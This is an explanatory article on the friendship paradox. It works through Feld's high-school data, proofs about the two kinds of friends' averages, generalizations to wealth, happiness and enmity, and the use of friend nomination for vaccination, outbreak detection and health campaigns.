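# The friendship paradox: why your friends have more friends than you

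## What did Scott Feld find, and why must it be so?

The friendship paradox is the finding that people's friends have, on average, more friends than people in general. The sociologist Scott Feld (1991), in *Why Your Friends Have More Friends Than You Do*, worked out the arithmetic behind it and illustrated it with friendships among high-school students. He didn't call it the friendship paradox. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, trace the phrase to Zuckerman and Jost in 1999 and note that it entered the literature only around 2010.

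Feld was interested in how people judge themselves. Someone who wonders whether they have enough friends will probably look at how many their friends have. That comparison is unfair because people with many friends appear in more people's circles. A person with 40 friends can make 40 people feel unpopular, while a person with one friend can make only that friend feel popular.

### Eight girls at Marketville

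Feld took his data from *The Adolescent Society* (1961), for which the sociologist James Coleman had asked students at several high schools to name their friends. Feld counted a friendship only when both students named each other. People and the links between pairs of them form a network, and a person's degree is the number of links they have, which here is their number of friends. To show the effect on a small scale, Feld picked eight girls from a school referred to as Marketville and gave them invented names.

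| Girl | Her friends | How many friends each of them has | Mean among her friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betty | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Sue | 4 | 1, 4, 3, 3 | 2.75 |
| Alice | 4 | 4, 2, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Jane | 2 | 4, 3 | 3.5 |
| Pam | 3 | 4, 4, 2 | 3.33 |
| Dale | 3 | 4, 4, 2 | 3.33 |
| Carol | 2 | 3, 1 | 2 |
| Tina | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The eight degrees add up to 20, so the mean is 20/8 = 2.5. A single list of everybody's friends, with repeats, has 20 entries. Sue and Alice appear four times each, Pam and Dale three times, Jane and Carol twice, and Betty and Tina once. The degrees of all 20 entries add up to 60, so their mean is 60/20 = 3. This is the average over friends, which counts each person's degree once for every time they appear as somebody's friend.

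Both calculations use the same girls but count each one a different number of times. Sue and Betty are equally likely to come up in a random draw from the eight girls, but Sue is four times as likely as Betty to come up in a draw from the list of 20. Statisticians call the second kind of draw size-biased sampling, meaning that a thing's chance of being drawn is proportional to its size, which here is a person's degree.

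Five of the eight (Betty, Jane, Pam, Dale and Tina) have fewer friends than their friends have on average. Sue and Alice have more, and Carol has the same number.

In the full data, 80 of the 146 Marketville girls with at least one mutual friend had fewer friends than their friends had on average, 41 had more, and 25 had the same number. The girls had a mean of 2.7 friends, and their friends had a mean of 3.4. Feld found the same pattern among the Marketville boys and among the girls and boys at the other schools.

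He also gives a figure of 74%, which is the share of girls with fewer than 3.4 friends. Of the 146 girls, 29 had one friend, 53 had two and 26 had three, for a total of 108. All 108 would have fewer friends than their own friends have on average if each girl's friends were a representative sample of all the friends on the list. In fact, 80 of the 146 girls, or 55%, did, because real circles are small and needn't resemble the whole list. Carol, for example, has two friends, which is below the average over friends of 3, but her own two friends also average two.

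Part of the 74% has nothing to do with friends of friends. A few girls with many friends pull the plain mean up to 2.7, which is more than a typical girl has, so 56% of the girls were already below it. Raising the threshold from 2.7 to 3.4 adds only the 26 girls with exactly three friends.

### Why the average over friends can't be lower

Let x stand for a person's degree. Someone with x friends appears on the long list x times, and each appearance adds x to the total, so that person contributes x² in all. Write Σ for "add up over everyone". The list has Σx entries and they add up to Σx², which means that

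average over friends = Σx² / Σx.

Divide the top and the bottom by the number of people. The bottom becomes the mean degree and the top becomes the mean of the squared degrees. The variance, the usual measure of how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean, equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. So the top is mean² + variance, and

average over friends = (mean² + variance) / mean = mean + variance / mean.

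For the eight girls the variance is 1.25, and 2.5 + 1.25/2.5 comes to 3, as it should.

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only when everyone has the same number of friends. In that case the two means are equal. In every other network the mean over friends is higher, no matter who is friends with whom or why.

How much higher the average over friends is depends on how widely degrees vary. Kumar, Krackhardt and Feld (2021), in *Interventions with Inversity in Unknown Networks Can Help Regulate Contagion*, used data on social ties between households in 75 villages in southern India. Across the villages, the mean degree averaged about 9.1 and the variance about 52. In a village with exactly those figures, the average over friends would be 14.8, more than 60% above the mean.

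People without friends never appear on the list, and Feld left them out of the plain mean too. Including them would lower that mean without changing the average over friends, so the gap he reports is, if anything, too small.

The links don't have to be mutual either. If people name others who may not name them in return, someone named by ten people appears ten times among the named. The same formula applies, with x as the number of people who name a given person, so the people named are on average more popular than the population they come from. Feld considered this a case of what he called the class size paradox, in which students experience classes as larger, on average, than they are. Lee and Jo place it in a broader category, the inspection paradox, which covers any sampling that favors items in proportion to their size.

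### The average of personal averages

A person who compares themselves with their friends, though, sees only their own circle, not the long list. The last column of the table gives each girl's own mean, and the average of those eight means is 2.99. Researchers often call this the ego-based mean, and the average over friends the alter-based mean.

The two averages weight people differently. Sue's four friends fill four places on the long list, and Betty's one friend fills one. In the average of personal averages, Betty's one friend counts as much as Sue's four together. In sampling terms, the average over friends is the expected degree of a random entry from the long list, while the average of personal averages is the expected degree of a random friend of a random person.

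Because of that reweighting, the derivation above doesn't cover the second average, which needs its own proof. *The friendship paradox in real and model networks* (Cantwell, Kirkley and Newman, 2020) gives a short one that goes link by link.

Take a link between a person with a friends and a person with b friends. The first person's personal average is the sum of their friends' degrees divided by a, so the second person contributes b/a to it. By the same reasoning the first person contributes a/b to the second person's average. The link therefore adds a/b + b/a to the sum of all the personal averages, and a little algebra turns this into

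a/b + b/a = 2 + (a − b)² / ab.

The last term is a square divided by a positive number, so each link contributes at least 2. Each link has two ends, so the degrees add up to twice the number of links. The personal averages therefore add up to at least the sum of the degrees. Dividing both sums by the number of people shows that the average of personal averages is at least the mean degree. The two are equal only if a = b on every link, that is, if everyone has the same number of friends as each of their friends.

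The algebra also shows where the excess comes from. For the eight girls, the leftover terms add up to 3.92, and more than half of that (2.25) comes from the one link between Betty, who has one friend, and Sue, who has four. Dividing 3.92 by eight gives 0.49, the difference between 2.5 and 2.99.

Feld stated where the minimum lies but didn't write out a proof like this one. Several people later found proofs independently. Kumar and colleagues mention a 2002 paper by Krackhardt and an online comment by Christian Borgs and Jennifer Chayes on a *New York Times* article.

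### Who is friends with whom

The average over friends is mean + variance/mean, so any two networks with the same degrees have the same average over friends, however their links are arranged. The average of personal averages does depend on the arrangement, and Feld drew four networks to show this. Each has 16 people, four with three friends and twelve with one, so in all four the mean is 1.5 and the average over friends is 2.

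In the first network, the four people with three friends are friends with one another, and the other twelve form six pairs. The average of personal averages is 1.5. In the last network, each of the four has three one-friend contacts of their own, and the average is 2.5. The two networks in between give 2.0 and 2.17. The link-by-link proof explains these differences. A link between people with the same number of friends adds 2 to the sum of personal averages. A link between a three-friend person and a one-friend person adds an extra 4/3, which raises the average over 16 people by 1/12. The four networks have 0, 6, 8 and 12 of these unequal links, in order.

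That first network doesn't fit the slogan "your friends have more friends than you". Nobody in it has a friend with more friends than they have, yet the average over friends (2) exceeds the mean (1.5). Lattanzi and Singer, in *The Power of Random Neighbors in Social Networks*, complain that Feld's inequality, though appealing, doesn't prove that individuals are likely to have fewer friends than their friends do. This seems right, because the inequality compares two averages and doesn't guarantee that most people, or even anyone, will have fewer than their friends do.

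Swapping partners can move a network along the range. If one link joins two poorly connected people and another joins two well-connected people, we can cut both and join each of the poorly connected people to a different one of the well-connected people, provided that they aren't friends already. Everyone keeps the same degree, so the average over friends doesn't change, but Kumar and colleagues prove that the average of personal averages always rises. In the networks above, one such swap raises it from 2.0 to 2.17.

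Either average can be the larger one, depending on a quantity that Kumar, Krackhardt and Feld (2024) call inversity in *On the friendship paradox and inversity*. Inversity is the correlation between the degree of the person at one end of a link and one divided by the degree of the person at the other end, with every link counted once in each direction. If well-connected people mostly have poorly connected friends, large degrees go with large reciprocals, so inversity is positive and the average of personal averages is larger. If well-connected people are mostly friends with each other, inversity is negative and the average over friends is larger. The two averages are equal when inversity is zero.

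*Two variants of the friendship paradox* (Lee, 2025) gives a simpler way to see this. Multiplying each personal average by that person's degree and adding up the results gives Σx² again, so the average over friends is an average of the personal averages, weighted by degree. It is higher than the unweighted average exactly when people with more friends tend to have friends with more friends. The difference between the two is the covariance between a person's degree and their friends' mean degree (a measure of how far the two rise and fall together), divided by the mean degree. In a star of five people, where the person in the middle is everyone else's only friend, the covariance is negative, and the average over friends is 2.5 while the average of personal averages is 3.4. In another of Lee's small examples, well-connected people tend to link to each other, and the average over friends is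 the higher of the two, at 2.57 against 2.5.

The ordinary correlation between the degrees at the two ends of a link is a less reliable guide than inversity. It usually indicates the right average, but Kumar and colleagues found networks in which it has the same sign as inversity, so it can indicate the wrong one.

The gap can be large in practice. In a Twitter network that Kumar and colleagues examined, the average of personal averages was almost twice the average over friends, and in a network from the photo site Flickr it was the other way round. In the Indian villages, inversity was mostly negative when the network's members were individuals but mostly positive when they were households, even though the household links were built from the same individual ties. The sign of inversity therefore depends on how the network is drawn as much as on the community.

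### A ceiling that doesn't hold

Feld also tried to work out how high the average of personal averages can go. Its lowest possible value is the mean. If friends are assigned at random, it equals mean + variance/mean, the same as the average over friends. He conjectured that the highest value is as far above the random case as the lowest is below it, at mean + 2 × variance/mean, because this symmetry seemed plausible and a star looked like an extreme case. A star reaches this value exactly. With one hub (a person with far more links than most others) and nine contacts who have no other friends, the mean is 1.8, the variance is 5.76, and both the formula and a direct count give 8.2.

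The conjecture is false. One counterexample is a network with a hub whose six contacts have no other friends, and a separate group of four people who are all friends with one another. The eleven degrees add up to 24, for a mean of 2.18, and the average over friends is 78/24 = 3.25, so the conjectured ceiling is 4.32. The personal average is 6 for each of the six contacts, 3 for each person in the group of four, and 1 for the hub. These add up to 49, so their mean is 49/11 = 4.45, which is above the ceiling.

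On its own, the star with six contacts has a value of 5.29, equal to its ceiling. Adding four people whose friends are just like themselves lowers both numbers, but it lowers the ceiling more.

The average of personal averages can exceed the ceiling even in a connected network. To build an example, we can give the hub 20 contacts instead of six, then cut one of its links and one link inside the group of four. We then join the hub to one of the two people who lost a friend in the group, and join the contact the hub lost to the other. Everyone is now connected through some chain of friends, and the average of personal averages is 16.04, above the ceiling of 15.46. The mean and variance therefore don't determine the maximum. The formula that Kumar and colleagues derive for the second average also involves the mean of the cubed degrees and the mean of the reciprocals of the degrees, and two networks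 with the same mean and variance can differ in both.

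## Is it true of most people, and of wealth, citations or happiness?

The popular version of the paradox, that most people have fewer friends than their friends do, doesn't follow from Feld's averages, and in some networks it's false.

Lee (2026), in *Friendship-paradox paradox*, gives a counterexample in which three of five people have more friends than their friends have on average. Everyone is friends with everyone else, except for one pair who aren't friends with each other. That pair have three friends each, and the other three people have four. Each of those three has two friends with four friends and two with three, for a mean of 3.5. The pair's friends all have four friends, so only the pair fall below their friends' mean. The paradox still holds for both averages, since the mean number of friends is 3.6, the average over friends is 3.67 and the average of personal averages is 3.7.

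The same construction works at any size. Cantwell and colleagues describe a network of 1,000 people in which every pair are friends except one. In it, 998 people have more friends than their friends have on average, but each by only about 0.002 of a friend. The other two each fall short by a whole friend, and their combined shortfall is slightly larger than the combined surplus of the other 998.

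It can happen in real data too. In a network of 115 US college football teams, linked if they played each other, Lee found that only 43% had fewer opponents than their opponents had on average. The teams had nearly equal numbers of opponents, so the mean (10.66) was almost the same as the average over opponents (10.73).

Chance alone can also bring the share close to half. Cantwell and colleagues studied large random networks in which every pair of people is equally likely to be friends. About 35% of people have more friends than their friends have on average when the mean number of friends is 8, 44% when it is 64, and 49% when it is 1,024. In such networks the variance in the number of friends is about equal to the mean, so friends have on average just one more friend than people in general. That difference matters little when the mean is 1,024, because the number of friends then typically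 varies by about 30 from one person to the next.

### How often most people do fall below

Friendship networks usually have a much wider spread. *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2011) analyzed all 721 million people who were active on Facebook in May 2011 and had at least one friend there. The mean number of friends was 190, the median was 99, and the average over friends was 635. Feld's formula then implies a standard deviation of about 290, well above the mean. Of these users, 92.7% had fewer friends than their friends had on average. Typically, only users with nearly 700 friends or more matched or exceeded their friends' average.

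In a 2021 survey of about 85,500 Facebook users, which Lee and Jo summarize, the figure was 78.8%. It covered only people who responded, so the lower figure doesn't show that the paradox had weakened. At Marketville, where nobody had hundreds of friends, the figure was 55%.

A comparison with the mean can exaggerate how unpopular someone is within their own circle. If a person's five friends have 3, 3, 4, 5 and 100 friends, the mean is 23, far more than the person's own five. But the median is 4, and three of the five have fewer friends than this person does. A single very popular friend can pull the mean far above the median, which is high only when many of the friends are popular.

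On Facebook, 83.6% of users had fewer friends than the median among their friends. This supports the popular claim more strongly than the 92.7% figure for the mean, because at least half of each such user's friends were more popular than the user. Lerman (2024) reports in *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* that between 70% and 90% of the members of various real networks have fewer friends than the median among their friends.

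Ties complicate these counts. Lee also counted the football teams with fewer links (opponents) than most of their opponents and got 84%, compared with 43% that had fewer than their opponents' mean. But Lee's measure includes every team for which fewer than half of its opponents have strictly fewer links, so a team is counted even if nearly all its opponents have the same number of links as it does.

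The paradox may not hold for a person's closest friends. Lee and Jo describe a study by Bagrow and colleagues of about 90,000 mobile phone users in a European country, which ranked each user's contacts by how much the two communicated. About 77% of users had fewer contacts than their contacts had on average. But users had, on average, more contacts than the people they communicated with most. The paradox came from more distant acquaintances, which suggests that it would often be wrong to say your best friends have more friends than you.

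### From friends to other qualities

Popular people are overrepresented among friends, so anything that goes with popularity should be overrepresented too. Eom and Jo (2014), in *Generalized friendship paradox in complex networks*, worked out when this happens. Let x be a person's degree and q their score on some quality, such as income. Each of the person's x places on the long list now adds q instead of x, so

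average over friends = Σxq / Σx.

Dividing the top and bottom by the number of people, as before, turns the top into the mean of xq, which equals the mean degree times the mean quality, plus the covariance between the two. Therefore

average over friends = mean quality + covariance / mean degree.

The average of a quality over friends exceeds its population mean exactly when the quality's covariance with degree is positive, meaning that the quality tends to rise with degree. Eom and Jo call this the generalized friendship paradox. If the quality is degree itself, the covariance is the variance of degree, which gives Feld's formula. For other qualities the covariance can be negative, and then the average over friends is below the population mean.

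Suppose each of the eight Marketville girls has a score of 5 minus her number of friends. The scores are 4, 1, 1, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 4, with a mean of 2.5. On the list of 20 friends, the low scores of Sue and Alice appear four times each and the high scores of Betty and Tina only once each. The scores on the list add up to 40, so the friends' average is 2.0, which is lower than the girls' own average.

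The direction is certain for a few qualities, because they depend only on the network. Higham, Hrobat and Tudisco (2025), in *Generalized Friendship Paradoxes in Network Science*, define loneliness as one divided by a person's number of friends. They prove that friends are never lonelier on average, with either of the two averages. For the eight girls, mean loneliness is 0.52 and the average over friends is 0.40.

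For some measures of a person's importance in a network, the average over friends is never below the mean over everyone. Higham (2018) proved this for eigenvector centrality in *Centrality-Friendship Paradoxes*. This measure gives everyone a score proportional to the sum of their friends' scores, so a link to an important person counts for more. Each person's friends have scores that add up to λ times that person's own score. Adding these sums over everyone counts each person's score q once for each of their x friends, so Σxq = λΣq. The average over friends is therefore the mean score times λ/mean degree, and λ is known to be at least the mean degree.

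Higham and colleagues extend the guarantee to several other measures, including Katz centrality, which counts all the routes that start from a person but gives longer routes less weight. The guarantee can fail if the measure is instead the number of two-step routes that start from a person, including those that return to that person. For example, a network might consist of a hub with six contacts who have no other friends, and a separate group of three mutual friends. The hub and its contacts each have six such routes and the other three people each have four, so the mean over people is 5.4, but the mean over friends is 5.33.

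### Coauthors, happiness and what shuffling shows

Only data can settle whether the paradox holds for citations, happiness or wealth. Eom and Jo used two networks of scientists, in which they linked any two who had written a paper together. The first had 242,592 authors and came from the 463,348 papers that the *Physical Review* journals published between 1893 and 2009. The second had 29,968 authors with Google Scholar profiles, whom Eom and Jo found by starting from one prominent network scientist and following lists of coauthors.

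In both networks, coauthors had more coauthors and more citations on average than authors in general. In the physics network they also had more publications and more citations per publication. Depending on the network and the characteristic, between 72% and 93% of authors fell below their coauthors' mean.

Percentages like these can arise from a skewed quality even if it has nothing to do with popularity. In the physics network, the number of publications rose strongly with the number of coauthors (a correlation of 0.79), but citations per publication hardly did (0.07). More than 70% of authors still fell below their coauthors' mean on citations per publication. When a few people have enormous scores, most people are below the overall mean, and a single high-scoring coauthor can put someone below their coauthors' mean.

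Researchers test whether a skewed distribution alone can produce the paradox by keeping the links, reassigning the scores to people at random, and repeating the comparison. Lee and Jo report that Kooti and colleagues did this for activity and other qualities on Twitter and the news-sharing site Digg. After shuffling, most comparisons with friends' means still showed a paradox, but most comparisons with their medians no longer did. Skew was therefore enough to produce the paradox for means, while the paradox for medians depended on which people had high scores and whom they were linked to.

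A share above 50% may still be lower than chance would give. Luceri and colleagues, also in Lee and Jo's review, used Twitter data from the 2020 US presidential election to measure how readily users passed on web links they had seen from others. About 54% of users scored below their contacts' mean, compared with 67% when the researchers rewired the network at random but kept everyone's degree.

Bollen and colleagues applied the shuffling test to happiness. They gave each of about 102,000 users in a Twitter network a score from −1 to 1, based on how positive the wording was in up to 3,200 of the user's tweets. Among the 39,110 users who had at least 15 friends and a score other than zero, 59% scored below their friends' mean, compared with about 50% after shuffling. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller difference on the blogging site LiveJournal, where the figures were 55% and 50%.

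So these sites do seem to have a happiness paradox, but it is much weaker than the paradox for friends. Shuffling removes both the correlation between happiness and number of friends and the similarity between friends, so we can't tell from the test which of them is responsible. The scores are also based on how people write in public, which may differ from how they feel.

### Enemies, and the evidence on wealth

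The arithmetic applies to any kind of link, including dislike. *The enmity paradox* (Ghasemian and Christakis, 2023) used data on 24,678 people in 176 villages in western Honduras. Villagers named the people they spent free time with, their closest friend, the people they discussed personal matters with, and those they didn't get along with. The study counted two people as friends or enemies if either named the other.

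On average, people had 6.89 friends, and those friends had 8.40. People had an average of 1.26 enemies, and those enemies had 3.40. People without enemies account for part of the difference between 1.26 and 3.40, because they lower the first figure but can't be anyone's enemy. When they are excluded, a person's enemies had on average 1.10 more enemies than the person did.

Friends also tended to have more enemies than the person who named them, and enemies tended to have more friends. Villagers with more friends also tended to have more enemies, so this follows from the rule for qualities, with the number of enemies as the quality. The pattern disappeared when Ghasemian and Christakis counted only mutual friendships and enmities, probably because so few of the dislikes were mutual.

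In the same study, people's friends were, on average, richer than they were, and so were their enemies. The difference was larger for friends because wealth was more closely related to having many friends than to having many enemies.

### When the two averages disagree

The covariance rule covers only the average over friends. In the average of personal averages, a person's score counts for more if their friends have few other friends, because it makes up the whole average of a friend who has one friend but only a tenth of the average of a friend who has ten. A person's total weight is the sum of 1/degree over all their friends. Cantwell and colleagues prove that the average of personal averages exceeds the mean score exactly when score is positively correlated with this weight.

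Well-connected people usually have large weights, so the two averages usually agree about a quality. But they can disagree, as an invented example with four people shows. Bea is friends with Ann, Cleo and Dora, and the only other friendship is between Cleo and Dora.

| Person | Number of friends | Score | Mean score of her friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bea | 3 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Cleo | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
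| Dora | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |

The mean score is 2.25. Bea, with the most friends, scores higher than Ann, with the fewest, so the score rises slightly with degree and the average over friends is 2.38. But the average of personal averages is only 2.17, because Bea is Ann's only friend, and Bea's low score is therefore Ann's whole personal average.

Evtushenko and Kleinberg (2021), in *Node-based Generalized Friendship Paradox fails*, prove that such a disagreement is possible even when the correlation between a quality and degree is arbitrarily close to 1, if the network is large enough. The disagreement is impossible only if everyone's weight in the network is an exact straight-line function of their degree. Stars have this property, but few other networks do. Evtushenko and Kleinberg generated 100,000 random ten-person networks, and only two had it.

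They then looked at the Facebook networks of 100 US colleges. The quality was the share of a user's friends who had the same gender entry as the user, with a blank counted as an entry. In nine of the networks, this share rose with the number of friends, yet the average of personal averages was below the mean. This quality is unusual because it already describes a person's friends, so nine in 100 isn't a good estimate of how often the two versions of the paradox would conflict for income or citations. The result does show that a positive correlation with popularity isn't enough to establish both versions.

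### The majority illusion

The same rules apply to traits that a person either has or lacks, such as smoking. If smokers score 1 and everyone else scores 0, the mean is the share of people who smoke. In an extreme case, called the majority illusion, a trait can be rare in the population but common among most people's friends.

In a hypothetical group of twelve people, two are hubs. Each hub is friends with all ten of the others, but the hubs aren't friends with each other. The other ten form five pairs of friends. If only the hubs smoke, 17% of the group smokes. But each of the other ten has three friends, two of whom smoke, so ten of the twelve people have mostly smokers for friends.

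The average over friends doesn't show this. The hubs fill 20 of the 50 places on the long list, so the average is 40%, more than double the true share but still a minority. It also matters a great deal who has the trait. If one of the five pairs smoked instead of the hubs, just as many people would smoke, but nobody would have a majority of smokers among their friends.

Lerman illustrates the effect with a well-known network of 34 members of a university karate club. Eight members, or 24%, have an imaginary trait. All but two of the other 26 see it in at least half of their friends, though for some this is a tie rather than a majority. The illusion is stronger when popular people have the trait and when they are mostly linked to less popular people, because a few popular friends can make up most of a small circle.

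Something similar happens on social media, where people can follow others who don't follow them back. Lerman describes work by Alipourfard and colleagues in which some topics seemed up to four times as popular in users' feeds as they really were. This happens only if users with many followers are more likely to post about the topic and their followers follow few other people.

A full majority illusion seems harder to find. Coletto and colleagues, whose work Lee and Jo summarize, studied about 105,000 Tumblr users who shared adult content. About 71% shared less of it than their friends did on average, but the majority illusion was rare.

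## Can asking people to name friends help detect epidemics and spread health practices?

Size-biased sampling distorts people's view of their own popularity, but it also helps in finding well-connected people. Asking random people to name a friend is an easy way to do this, because the friends they name tend to have more connections than they do. Researchers have proposed using this method to target vaccinations, detect epidemics early and spread health practices.

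### Vaccinating acquaintances

In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (2003), Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed a simple way to choose whom to vaccinate. Health workers would pick people at random, ask each to name a random acquaintance, and vaccinate the acquaintance instead.

They calculated what share of a population must be immune to stop an infection from spreading through the network. In model networks where a few hubs have a huge number of links, random vaccination has to cover nearly everyone, because it misses too many of the hubs that keep the network connected. Vaccinating acquaintances lowers the threshold to about 25%. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) gives a similar range, 20–25%, and notes that vaccinating the hubs directly is even more efficient.

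The 25% refers to vaccinations, and the number of interviews is higher because people keep naming the same hubs. In one of the model networks, it takes about 81 interviews for every 100 people in the population, or about 40 if each person names more than one acquaintance. But the method can start before an outbreak does. Cohen and colleagues also expected people to cheat less than if they reported their own number of contacts, which someone who wanted the vaccine could exaggerate.

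How much better acquaintance vaccination works than random vaccination depends on the network. Lee and Jo describe epidemics that Manzo and van de Rijt simulated using a French survey of close contacts among 2,029 people. In a version where few of a person's contacts knew each other, the infection peaked at 437 people with no vaccination, 174 with random vaccination, 62 with acquaintance vaccination and 16 when the hubs were vaccinated. Yang and colleagues found a smaller gain in simulations on the networks of 75 Indian villages. Random vaccination cut total infections by 32.3%, and vaccinating nominated contacts cut them by a further 10.7%.

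Vaccinating the best-connected people worked best in both studies, but it requires a fairly complete map of the network. In simulations by Rosenblatt and colleagues, versions of acquaintance vaccination did better once more than half of the people were missing from the map.

### Friends as an early warning

In *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, Christakis and Fowler (2010) used the same idea to detect epidemics. Researchers draw a random sample of people, ask each of them to name a few friends, and watch both groups for illness. If cases rise earlier among the friends, an epidemic is probably on its way to everyone else.

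The named friends should fall ill earlier because they have more contacts who might infect them. They also tend to be more central, meaning fewer links separate them from whoever catches the disease first. Nobody has to map the network or count anyone's friends to find them, because well-connected people are more likely to be named.

Watching both groups also helps show how something spreads. If an advertising campaign reaches everyone at once, for example, both groups should respond at about the same time. A delay between the groups' responses suggests that people are passing on what is spreading to each other.

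Christakis and Fowler tried the method at Harvard College in the fall of 2009, during the H1N1 flu epidemic. They enrolled 319 students chosen at random from the 6,650 undergraduates, and 425 students whom at least one of the 319 had named as a friend. From September 1 to December 31 they tracked diagnoses by the university's medical staff. They also asked students about their symptoms in an initial questionnaire and, from October 23, in twice-weekly emails. A student who reported a fever and at least two other symptoms, such as a cough or a headache, counted as a case.

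In both groups, the total number of cases followed an S-shaped curve. The curves separated and then came together again, so the friends seem to have fallen ill sooner rather than more often. Christakis and Fowler fitted a standard S-curve to the data to estimate how much earlier the friends fell ill. They also repeated the analysis for each day of the epidemic, using only the data up to that day, to find when the difference first became statistically significant.

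| | Medical diagnoses | Self-reported symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had flu | 8% | 32% |
| Friends' lead | 13.9 days | 3.2 days |
| Lead first significant | day 16 | day 39 |
| Estimated peak of the epidemic | day 62 | day 122 |

The warning based on diagnoses came 46 days before the peak. The longer 83-day lead from self-reports means little. It runs from day 39 to day 122, the last day of the study, so we can't tell from the data whether cases had peaked by then. Day 39 was October 9, two weeks before the emails began, so the early self-reports must have come from students' memories.

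The 46-day figure is more convincing but rests on few cases. Eight percent of 744 students is about 60 people, and most of them fell ill well after day 16. Testing for a difference every day also makes it more likely that one will appear by chance.

Oddly, the lead was also four times as long for diagnoses as for symptoms in the same students. Perhaps the friends were quicker to see a doctor, rather than catching flu two weeks earlier. The researchers had asked for the names of students "who you think would like to participate", and people who are keen to join a health study may also be keen to get medical care. The estimates held up when Christakis and Fowler adjusted for vaccination, sex, class year and playing on a college team, but none of these measures how readily someone sees a doctor. Self-reports can also obscure a real difference, because other illnesses can cause the same symptoms.

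Other results do support the network explanation. For each additional time a student was named as a friend, flu tended to come 5.7 days earlier based on diagnoses and 8.0 days earlier based on self-reports, so this pattern doesn't depend on who goes to the doctor. Students who merely considered themselves popular were not diagnosed significantly earlier. The study is good evidence that the friends fell ill earlier on one campus in one season, but 3.2 days is probably a safer estimate of their lead than 13.9.

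Friends are also only a stand-in for the people someone might infect. Coviello, Franceschetti and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting and containing epidemic risk using on-line friendship networks*, compared friendships on the review site Yelp with likely encounters, defined as two users reviewing the same business on the same day. Of 72,786 users with at least one friend and one likely encounter, only 9,527 had likely encountered any of their friends. Still, in simulations where the infection spread through these encounters, vaccinating random friends of random users worked better than vaccinating users at random. This is probably because users with many friends also tended to have many encounters, even if these were with different people.

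### Later tests

The Harvard result needs to be replicated, but it doesn't seem to have been. Lee and Jo's November 2026 review describes no later test of friend groups in a real outbreak of COVID-19 or any other disease. The later tests it describes used online messages or simulated infections.

Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues (2014), in *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks*, tested the method on hashtags, the topic labels that Twitter users add to their messages. They compared random samples of 50,000 users with equally large groups of people those users followed. Across 32 popular hashtags, the friend groups started using a hashtag 7.1 days earlier on average. In a second test, on 24 new hashtags, the friend groups used the hashtag first about 80% of the time, by a few hours to 20 days.

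Some of that lead came from the friends tweeting more. They sent an average of 154 tweets in six months, against 55 for the random users, and someone who tweets more will probably use any given hashtag sooner. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the times of the tweets. For about 65% of the hashtags, the real lead was outside the range that the shuffled data produced.

They also found that a small sample contains too few cases, while in a large one the two groups overlap so much that the difference between them disappears.

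Sun and colleagues, whose work Lee and Jo summarize, used a week of travel-card records from about 3 million bus passengers in Singapore. They linked passengers who had been in contact on a bus and simulated an infection. The friend group had 442 contacts on average, compared with 239 for the random group, and caught the infection earlier. But watching the 0.01% of passengers with the most contacts, about 300 people, gave an earlier and more consistent warning. So if the whole network is known, there's little reason to watch friends instead of the people with the most contacts.

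### Tracing infections backward

Once an outbreak has started, backward tracing is an even better way to find hubs. It means looking for the person who infected a patient, whereas contact tracers often look for people the patient may have infected.

Backward tracing favors hubs for two reasons. Someone with k contacts can catch the disease from any of k people, and can then infect the k − 1 others. The chance that backward tracing leads to this person is therefore proportional to k(k − 1), at least early on, when most contacts can still catch the disease.

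A random link is five times as likely to lead to a person with ten contacts as to a person with two. Backward tracing is 45 times as likely to reach the person with ten (10 × 9 = 90, against 2 × 1 = 2).

Lee and Jo describe simulations by Kojaku and colleagues on a network of real contacts among 567 people in Copenhagen. Backward tracing cut the peak of the epidemic by about 50%, compared with about 15% for the random group. Unlike acquaintance vaccination, backward tracing can't begin until people are ill.

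### Spreading a health practice

If well-connected people catch infections early and pass them on, teaching them a health practice might also help it spread. In friend-nomination targeting, researchers choose people at random, ask them to name friends, and give the treatment or message to those friends instead.

Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for seeding social networks*, tested this in Mumbai with iron-fortified salt, which helps prevent anemia. The trial covered 2,491 women in 50 residential buildings. In 30 of the buildings, 20% of the women received information and coupons for the salt. Depending on the building, these were random women, friends of random women, or pairs of a random woman and her friend.

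| Who received the information | Reported buying the salt | Redeemed a coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Friends of random women | 21.1% | 13.6% |
| Pairs | 21.7% | 11.2% |
| Random women | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Nobody | 6.7% | 0% |

The percentages cover all the women in the buildings, not only those who received the information. The difference in purchases looks large, but the estimates are imprecise because there were so few buildings. Friends had a statistically significant advantage over random women only for coupons. Pairs had a significant advantage only for purchases, and it was no longer significant after Alexander and colleagues adjusted for the women's backgrounds and the buildings' networks.

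It's also unclear how much of the gain came from women influencing one another. In the friend-targeted buildings, 13.6% of women redeemed coupons, and women who had received the information themselves accounted for 11.9 of those percentage points. Alexander and colleagues note that named friends may be more open to trying something new. Women who hadn't received the information accounted for a larger share of the reported purchases (8.4 of the 21.1 points), but some women buy the salt anyway, as 6.7% did in the untargeted buildings.

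*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) describes a much larger trial, with 24,702 people in 176 villages in western Honduras. Health workers counseled selected households on maternal and child health every month for 22 months. The share of households selected varied by village, from none to all. In some villages the researchers picked households at random, and in others they picked friends of random households. Two years after the start, they measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices among everyone in the study.

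For 34 of the 117 outcomes, friend nomination required counseling fewer households than random targeting did for a village to do about as well as villages where every household was counseled. For example, to spread the belief that fathers should go along to prenatal care, counseling 39% of households was enough with random targeting and 32% with friend nomination. Across the 34 outcomes, friend nomination reduced the share of households that needed counseling by an average of 7.4 percentage points.

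But even in the households that received it, the counseling clearly affected only 33 of the 117 outcomes. Friend nomination did better on 12 of those 33. The other 22 of its 34 successes are hard to interpret because they were on outcomes where the counseling had no clear effect to spread.

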